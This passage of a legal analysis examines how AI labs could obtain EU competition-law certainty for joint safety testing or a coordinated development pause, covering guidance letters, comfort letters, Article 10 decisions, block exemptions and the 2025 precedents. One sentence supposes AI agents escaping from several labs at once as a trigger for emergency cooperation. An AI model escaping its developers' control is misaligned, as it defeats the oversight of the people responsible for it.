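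When Hua and Belfield wrote in 2021, the AI Act was only a proposal, and its first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. They could therefore compare cooperation with a situation where labs had few legal duties to test their models. The same agreement would add less today because the Act now requires some of that testing.

The pacing proposals of 2026 also differ in kind from the Assist Clause, under which others would help a project that is about to win. Under the pacing proposals, several close rivals would slow down together, with no leader to assist. The clause may even speed up the leader, whereas a pause delays every lab, so the labs can't defend a pause by arguing that it brings a better product sooner.

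Hua and Belfield also expected little new competition, because entry would be expensive and established developers would have large advantages. The OECD's figures on new developers suggest that this was too pessimistic about entry in general, though it may still be right about the most capable models.

### Later EU commentary

Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, addressed pacing directly on the Platform Law Blog in September 2026. According to a PYMNTS summary, he thinks discussions of common safety standards may be lawful provided they do not make it harder for companies to enter the market or expand.

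This is a sensible test for Agreement B, where the main danger is that small developers can't get or afford the required tests. It is less useful for Agreement C, because a pause that binds only its signatories can deprive customers of better models even if it leaves newcomers entirely free.

Huijts also considers whether the EU's Digital Services Act could fill gaps in the AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce certain systemic risks, but it applies only to a limited extent to an internal model that isn't part of the regulated service. This gives the labs another reason to argue that an agreement on internal models would go beyond their existing legal duties.

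European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* looks at cooperation that the law itself encourages. The AI Act relies on codes of practice that companies help to write. When they discuss how to comply, they may reveal more than the technical language suggests:

- A risk assessment can show where a company sees its weaknesses and plans to invest.
- Documentation can reveal how capable and how finished a model is.
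- Safety protocols can help rivals estimate its costs.
- Plans for putting the rules into practice can give away release dates.

The post relies on a recent case about Portuguese banks that had exchanged commercial information. Consumer law required them to disclose some of it, and the Court of Justice held that a required disclosure does not infringe Article 101 if it affects the market no more than complying with the law already does. The national court still upheld the finding of infringement, because the banks had exchanged more than the law required. Labs could therefore rely on the AI Act for information it requires them to disclose, but not for anything else they discuss at the same meeting.

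The European Law Blog post describes sharing safety information as riskier than Hua and Belfield did. They thought reports of past incidents posed little risk unless they revealed a company's current technology. But incident reports usually have to be recent to be useful, and recent reports are more likely to reveal current technology, so the two views are closer than they seem.

### The American objection to weighing safety

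In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November poll of antitrust experts, most respondents opposed a formal exemption for AI safety cooperation but saw value in official guidance. The Chamber quotes them anonymously and gives no totals. One preferred regulation to any agreement between developers, and another noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anti-competitive standards.

The objection most relevant to Europe came from an expert respondent who did not want authorities to let benefits unrelated to competition offset a loss of competition. The respondent thought such balancing was arguably unlawful, was beyond the agencies' expertise, and could lead them to weigh many other social goals. The legal objection rests on *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which an engineers' association had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that lower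 prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

Article 101(3) largely removes the legal part of this objection. The Treaty requires authorities to consider whether an agreement's benefits justify its restrictions, so a European court could not reject the engineers' argument simply because it was about safety. The court would ask whether the ban had made buildings safer, whether clients were at least compensated for higher fees, and why design standards or inspections would not have been enough. The engineers would probably still lose, either on the evidence or because they had eliminated too much competition. Hua and Belfield call the exemption similar to the American rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's effects on competition. That comparison is misleading for a pause, because the European exemption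 can count benefits unrelated to competition and can apply even to restrictions by object.

The concern about expertise also applies in Europe, because a national judge is no better able than an American agency to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The concern about other social goals applies only in part, because the four conditions exclude goals whose benefits the companies cannot prove or do not share with customers.

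Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, according to Mondaq. This argument bears on the third condition, that the restrictions be indispensable, and in the EU the labs would have to rebut it with evidence.

Felstead, who warned in June that US law might prevent a coordinated pause, proposes statutory safe harbours. Holland & Knight also see a possible role for them, because existing US law on joint research offers only partial protection. The nearest European equivalent would be a block exemption for safety agreements. The Commission can exempt a category in advance only if it is sufficiently certain that the agreements in it meet all four conditions of Article 101(3). It might be certain enough about agreements to share incident reports, but probably not about agreements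 to pause, because nobody has yet shown how the benefits of a pause reach customers.

### The least examined condition

These writers broadly agree that common safety standards are easier to defend than limits on development. Hua and Belfield worry most about the loss of rivals and the sharing of secrets, while Huijts worries most about barriers to newcomers. Of the four conditions for exemption, they give the least attention to consumers' fair share of the benefits.

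Hua and Belfield state the rule correctly but rarely apply it in detail. They say that mutual monitoring should satisfy both this condition and the fourth as long as some competitors remain outside the system. The court in *Compagnie Générale Maritime* rejected a similar argument from the shipping lines. On release norms, they come closer to the real difficulty when they observe that safety gains from withholding research are harder to measure than those from a standard for fire alarm batteries.

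Relying on remaining competition makes sense for cost savings, since a company with strong rivals is more likely to lower its prices when its costs fall. It doesn't work for catastrophic risk, because a pause that makes a pandemic less likely makes every customer safer, however much the labs compete. The question is whether that extra safety makes up for the wait for better models. Hua and Belfield do not make that comparison, and PYMNTS' summary of Huijts mentions none.

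## How labs could obtain legal certainty

Labs that pause together have to decide for themselves whether their agreement meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). They can ask the European Commission for its view first, but it does not have to reply, and a favourable reply would not stop their customers from suing.

### What companies lost in 2004

From 1962 until 2004, a company could notify its agreement to the Commission and have some protection from fines while it waited for a decision. If the Commission granted an exemption, national courts had to respect it for as long as it lasted. The washing machine manufacturers' exemption lasted until the end of 2001.

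Companies notified tens of thousands of agreements in the first few years, but the Commission could formally decide only a handful a year. It closed most files informally, often with a comfort letter in which officials wrote that they saw no reason to act. Comfort letters did not bind national courts. Companies also could not enforce an agreement that needed an exemption until the Commission granted one.

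The loss of the old system matters more to labs planning a pause than to most companies, because a formal exemption would have settled, at least for national judges, how likely a catastrophe was and whether the pause helped.

Labs can discuss a planned request informally and in confidence with the Commission's competition department, then ask for a written answer. A summary of Constantin's September article states that Europe has "nobody to ask", which is true of a waiver like the one Amodei wants from the US government but wrong if it means that labs cannot approach anyone. Perhaps more importantly, Constantin also wrote that nobody had asked Brussels for clearance.

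### The cost of a wrong self-assessment

Suppose a lab has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €3 billion from frontier models in Europe. At the 10% maximum, the fine would be €2 billion, but it would probably be lower. Under its 2006 guidelines on fines, the Commission takes a percentage of the affected sales and multiplies it by the length of the infringement in years. For agreements that limit output, it adds 15% to 25% of one year's sales, however short the infringement was. At 16% for both parts, a six-month pause would cost the lab:

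(€3 billion × 16% × 0.5) + (€3 billion × 16%) = €720 million

The fine for a year-long pause would be €960 million, only a third more than for the shorter pause. Keeping a pause short would therefore do more to help the labs qualify for the exemption than to reduce the fine.

Damages could be much larger than this fine. In the earlier example, a six-month pause costs EU customers €10 billion, about fourteen times as much. Each lab would normally be liable for the whole loss and would have to recover the other labs' shares from them. Customers would struggle to prove what they lost by not having a model that had not been built. But EU law presumes that cartels cause harm, so if a court classified the pause as a cartel, the labs would have to rebut that presumption.

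Any party could also rely on the agreement being void, including a lab that had signed willingly and now wanted to resume training early.

A lab can't rely on legal advice to protect it from a fine. *Schenker* (2013) concerned Austrian freight forwarders that had coordinated their prices. An Austrian court had accepted their arrangement as a minor cartel under national law, and a law firm had advised them that it was lawful. The Court of Justice held that neither a lawyer's advice nor a national competition authority's decision exempts a company from a fine for breaking EU law. A company is at fault if it must have known that its conduct restricted competition, even if it sincerely believed the conduct was legal. Labs that agreed to stop training would struggle to claim they didn't know that the agreement reduced competition between them.

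Legal advice can still help the labs draft a better agreement, but they bear the risk if the advice is wrong.

### Why a national authority cannot clear an agreement

National competition authorities also apply Article 101, but they cannot declare a lab's agreement lawful. In *Tele2 Polska* (2011), the Polish authority had investigated the country's former telephone monopoly and found no abuse of its dominant position. The Court of Justice held that a national authority may close such a case because it sees no grounds for action, but may not decide that the company has complied with EU law. Such a decision could prevent the Commission from finding an infringement later, and the rules would then differ from one country to another. The case was about Article 102, but the same limit applies under Article 101.

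A national authority can still give informal advice, as the Dutch authority did on the coal plants. This works best for an agreement that mainly affects one country. The labs sell their models in all 27 member states, so favourable advice from the Dutch authority would not prevent the French or Italian authority from investigating.

### The available routes

| Route | Who can start it | Whom it binds | Use since 2004 |
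|---|---|---|---|
| Informal guidance letter | The labs | Nobody, though the Commission should not fine applicants who rely on it | Two known letters |
| Finding of inapplicability (Article 10) | The Commission | National authorities and courts | Apparently none |
| Emergency comfort letter | Companies or their association | Nobody | A couple, in the pandemic |
| Commitments | Companies under investigation | The companies, but not national courts | Dozens |
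| Block exemption | The Commission, if the Council has authorised it | Everyone | Several, none for AI safety |
| Guidelines | The Commission | In practice, the Commission | Regular |
| Legislation | The Commission, by proposing it | Everyone | Farming has an exception, AI does not |

Before any investigation, the labs can request only a guidance letter or a comfort letter, and neither binds a court. The routes that bind courts depend on the Commission or the legislature.

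### Informal guidance letters

Under the European Commission's current rules, the *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), a request for guidance must pass two tests. It must raise a question that existing law and published guidance do not answer clearly enough, and a public answer must add legal certainty. For the second test, the Commission considers the economic importance of the product, whether the agreement serves an EU priority, how much the companies are investing and whether others are likely to adopt similar agreements.

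Applicants who pass both tests are still not entitled to a guidance letter, as *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2022) points out. The Commission can decline to issue one because it has other priorities. It has no deadline, but it must tell applicants in writing if it declines.

Asking also carries some risk. Even if the labs withdraw their request, the Commission keeps the information and can use it to start an investigation. It can also share the request with national authorities, which could make their own inquiries.

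The main benefit of a letter is protection from fines. The European Commission will in principle not fine applicants for what they did in good faith reliance on it. This protection is narrower than it sounds:

- It covers the applicants. A lab that joins the agreement later can't be sure of the same treatment, which is awkward for an agreement that is supposed to stay open to newcomers.
- It ends if the facts change materially, and in frontier AI that can happen within months.
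- The Commission can examine the agreement again, and doesn't have to revoke its letter before it imposes a fine.
- National authorities and courts may take the letter into account but don't have to follow it. They could still impose fines or award damages.

A letter from the Commission would probably still help in court. A judge deciding whether an AI safety test is worth a short delay would have little other guidance, and would need a reason to disagree with the Commission.

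### The two letters of July 2025

The Commission could issue guidance letters under a 2004 notice but never did, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Competition*. It issued its first two letters under the 2022 notice in July 2025, as Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* reports. It does not appear to have issued another since.

The first went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group. It wanted to join other operators in buying battery-powered vehicles that move containers around a port. Few ports used them, because they were expensive and one supplier's chargers did not fit another's vehicles. The operators planned to pool their future demand and agree on minimum technical specifications. *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law?* (Claude, Fearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Commission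 accepted the plan on three conditions. Each operator had to remain free to buy separately, the operators had to cap the demand they pooled, and they could exchange only strictly necessary sensitive information.

The second letter concerned the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group, through which car companies would jointly negotiate licences for standard-essential patents, which a company must use if its product follows a technical standard, such as one for mobile data. Patent owners might worry that the buyers would combine to force down royalties. The Commission concluded that the group did not restrict competition by object and was unlikely to do so by effect. According to Claude and colleagues, the Commission required the group to stay open to other car companies, let patent owners choose whether to negotiate with it, and limit information exchange to what the negotiations needed.

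The group's founders included BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, the same three carmakers as in the diesel emissions case, when Mercedes-Benz was called Daimler. They first went to the German competition authority, which reviewed the plan in June 2024, according to Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory*. They still had a reason to go to the European Commission, because a national authority can't clear an agreement for the whole EU.

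Both letters are encouraging for Agreement B, the common minimum of tests. The Commission let close competitors agree on technical requirements, on condition that they kept membership open, choices independent and information exchange limited. Agreement B could meet all three conditions.

The two letters offer much less support for a pause. The port operators wanted to buy new equipment and the carmakers wanted to license technology, so neither group was agreeing to produce or develop less. Claude and colleagues also do not describe the Commission as weighing a restriction against its benefits in either letter, which is what the labs in Agreement C would be asking it to do.

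The Commission took about seven months to issue the port letter, from APM Terminals' application in December 2024 to the reply in July 2025. At that pace, labs that applied on the first day of a six-month pause could finish it before they got an answer. The guidance applies for five years and only within the European Economic Area, according to CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*. The public version followed on 3 September, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025).

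### The pandemic comfort letter

The Commission can act faster in an emergency. On 8 April 2020, four weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers. Hospitals were running short of medicines for COVID-19 patients, and the companies wanted to estimate demand together, find spare capacity and decide which factory should switch to which medicine. Competitors that divided up production like this would normally risk a heavy fine.

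The Commission accepted the plan as a temporary measure. Any manufacturer could join, and the companies had to keep records of their meetings and could exchange only the confidential information the project needed. On the same day, the Commission published general guidance on cooperation during the pandemic. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022) counts only "a couple" of such letters and suggests that the experience persuaded the Commission to revise its guidance system.

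This letter is the best precedent for urgent cooperation after an AI incident. If agents escaped from several labs at once, the labs could ask for a similar letter covering an emergency version of Agreement A, which would let them share attack data and coordinate repairs.

The drug makers' comfort letter is a weaker precedent for a pause. The drug makers cooperated to produce more of what customers urgently needed, and hospital records showed officials the shortage. Labs would be withholding something customers wanted because of a danger most of those customers had never experienced. A comfort letter for a pause would be more plausible after a serious accident, but labs would want one before then.

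### Commission decisions

Under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3). Such a decision is the closest remaining equivalent to the individual exemptions the Commission granted before that Regulation, and national authorities and courts may not contradict it.

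The labs can suggest an Article 10 decision but can't apply for one. The Commission acts on its own initiative, and only if the EU's public interest requires it. The Regulation's preamble refers to exceptional cases, particularly those involving new types of agreement whose legality earlier cases have not settled. A coordinated pause fits that description fairly well. But Kluwer Competition Law Blog found in October 2022 that the Commission had apparently never taken such a decision. It took 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

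Before it adopted a decision on Agreement C, the Commission would have to publish a summary and give outsiders at least a month to comment. It would also take political responsibility for a halt in development by most of an industry, and if it were willing to do that, it might prefer to propose a law.

Companies can also offer commitments once the Commission has opened an investigation and explained its concerns. Labs that had already begun a pause might offer to shorten it or to let an independent evaluator decide when it ended. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the case without deciding whether there was an infringement. If a company later breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its turnover without having to prove an infringement.

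Commitments are common, but they limit the damage from an investigation rather than clear an agreement in advance. The Commission considers them inappropriate where it intends to impose a fine, which is a real possibility for a restriction by object. They also leave private claims open. In *Gasorba* (2017), the tenants of a Spanish petrol station challenged their supply contract with Repsol although the Commission had accepted commitments on contracts of that kind. The Court of Justice held that a national court could still examine the contract.

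### Block exemptions, guidelines and legislation

A block exemption would give the labs much firmer protection, because national courts have to apply it. The Commission needs the Council's authorisation to exempt each category of agreement. A 1971 Council regulation already authorises block exemptions for agreements on applying standards, on joint research and on specialisation (where companies divide up what they make). The Commission has used it for research and specialisation, but apparently not for standards.

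Agreement B could plausibly fit the category of standards. Agreement A fits less easily, unless the labs share results as part of joint research. Agreements C and D do not fit any of the three categories, so the Council would first have to pass a new regulation.

Guidelines are easier to adopt. The Commission can write them without the Council or Parliament, and in practice it has to follow them or explain why it hasn't. A chapter on AI safety could extend the soft safe harbour to common tests and set out how to measure the overlap between users and the people at risk. The labs would still have to assess their own agreement. The Commission warns that its 2023 guidelines are not a "checklist" that companies can apply mechanically.

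The main drawback is how long guidance can take. The 2023 guidelines took nearly four years from the start of the review, though the pandemic guidance took weeks. A letter on one agreement can also be a step towards general guidance. After the automotive letter, Steptoe thought the Commission might cover similar negotiation groups in its new rules on technology licences. The Commission adopted the revised guidelines on those licences on 16 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on application of Article 101 of the Treaty*.

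Legislation requiring a pause would remove the problem, but legislation is slow, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Act offers a partial substitute. If a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require its provider to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it. A provider can also offer safety commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

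If each lab offered its commitments separately, there would be no agreement for Article 101 to prohibit. The labs could not first meet to decide what each would offer, because that would itself be an agreement. This route works better for a model that has failed a test than for the next generation of models, because the Act may not cover a research model that a lab never sells.

### The reform of Regulation 1/2003

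The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, which replaced notification with self-assessment. It began evaluating the Regulation in March 2022, published its findings in September 2024 and consulted the public from 10 July to 2 October 2025. A workshop followed in December, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*.

The reform is mostly about investigations. The European Commission's *EU Antitrust procedural rules* explains that the existing tools date from a time of paper files, and that the Commission and national authorities now often enforce the same rules in parallel. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) summarises responses from 73 companies, law firms and other participants on remote inspections, compulsory interviews, orders to preserve evidence, emergency measures and access to the Commission's files. None of the proposals Noerr reports would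 let companies clear an agreement in advance.

The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, consult Parliament late that year and seek the member states' agreement from 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). The third quarter appears to have ended without a proposal. Even if the proposal included a new route to legal certainty, labs could hardly use it before 2027.

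AI safety agreements did not feature in the consultation, which closed almost a year before Amodei proposed pacing. The labs could still ask for an amendment. European Commission (2025) gives Article 103 of the Treaty as the legal basis, so the Council decides and Parliament is only consulted. The labs would therefore have to persuade national governments. A modest request would be a right to apply for an Article 10 decision on agreements that address a serious public danger, with a deadline for the Commission's reply. The Commission already has a deadline for giving farmers opinions on their sustainability agreements.

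### A request on Agreement B

Agreement B is the best candidate for a guidance letter. The labs should apply together, so that each of them counts as an applicant, and before any of them changes its behaviour. Under the 2022 notice, their request would contain:

1. The names of all the labs and a single contact address.
2. Specific questions. "Is B lawful?" is too broad. The labs could ask whether AI safety counts as a sustainability objective, and whether they can keep dangerous test questions confidential and still give newcomers fair access.
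3. The facts, including the draft agreement, the tests, their cost and duration, the number of qualified evaluators and the information each lab would receive about the others.
4. An explanation of why existing law does not answer the questions. The 2023 guidelines discuss environmental and social standards at length, but not tests that become useless once their contents are public.
5. Reasons why a public answer would be valuable. The labs could point to the size of the AI market, the Commission president's support for pacing and the likelihood that other developers would adopt the same tests.
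6. Their own legal assessment, first of whether B restricts competition and then of the four conditions.
7. A declaration that, to the best of their knowledge, no court or competition authority in a member state is already dealing with the agreement. The Californian lawsuit wouldn't prevent a request, but a similar claim in Amsterdam would.
8. A list of business secrets, such as unreleased models and launch dates.

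The fourth and sixth items conflict. If the labs argue that B obviously meets every condition of the soft safe harbour, the Commission may reply that the question is not new. The labs should say which conditions B clearly meets and ask only about the others. The Commission can choose to answer only some of the questions.

### The file on each condition

The labs also need a file of evidence that the agreement meets the Article 101(3) conditions, in case the Commission declines to give its view or someone sues. They should start it before they sign, because documents from that time are more convincing than reasons lawyers assemble after a claim.

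| Condition | Evidence to keep for Agreement B |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gain | Faults that the common tests found and a lab's own tests had missed, what the lab did about them, and which tests the AI Act already required |
| Fair share | The cost and delay for each model, and surveys or loss data showing what users gain |
| Indispensability | Cases in which a lab skipped or shortened a test under time pressure, and the reasons for rejecting a voluntary label |
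| Remaining competition | Price changes, customer switching, and how long small and large developers wait for an evaluator |

A short calculation would help the labs show that users receive a fair share of the benefits. In the earlier example, a six-month pause costs each user €50, or about €0.27 a day. If B delays a model by five days, and the cost rises evenly with time, each user loses about €1.40. Avoiding the catastrophe is worth €33,000 to each user, so B breaks even if it lowers the probability by about 0.004 percentage points, a change too small to measure. The labs would do better to show that fixing the faults prevented at least €1.40 of ordinary fraud and data loss per user.

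The labs should update the file whenever the tests change. If three years of testing found nothing that the labs would have missed on their own, they should drop or redesign the tests.

The labs should also assume that the Commission will read most of the file. In its investigations, confidentiality protects advice from independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. It does not cover advice from a company's own lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), or from lawyers qualified only in the United States. An American lab could easily overlook this and discuss the weakest parts of its case in an internal memo.

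### Why the Commission might decline on Agreement C

The Commission could refuse to answer a request on Agreement C, the six-month pause, if the labs asked too early or too late. It doesn't consider hypothetical questions, but labs can ask about an agreement before they carry it out if their plans are well advanced. If they had not decided which capability would trigger the pause, or who would test for it, the Commission could fairly tell them to ask again later. If they waited until the pause was over, it would refuse because it doesn't advise on agreements that companies no longer apply.

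The Commission could also reply that the law is already clear. After the Irish beef and diesel cases, an agreement by most of an industry to stop developing its main product looks like a restriction by object, and the 2004 guidelines explain how the four conditions work. The labs' main difficulty is proving that the pause lowers the risk. A guidance letter is a poor way to resolve this, because the Commission relies mainly on what the applicants submit and does not investigate fully. If it got the facts wrong, it would have encouraged what may be a serious infringement.

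The labs can reasonably argue that their case is novel, because no court or authority has decided whether a lower risk of catastrophe is an efficiency gain, or how to measure the overlap when the people at risk include everyone. The economic importance of AI and von der Leyen's speech should also satisfy the public interest test. But the Commission can still decline because of its enforcement priorities, and by then the labs would have given it a detailed description of their plan.

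The labs could reduce this risk by first talking to the competition department in confidence, and by asking about the conditional version of C, which stops only labs whose own models fail the test. They could ask only about the two legal points and leave out the size of the risk. An answer would not confirm that the pause is legal, but the labs would learn whether they could count the safety of all their users as a benefit, which they need to know before commissioning surveys or risk estimates.
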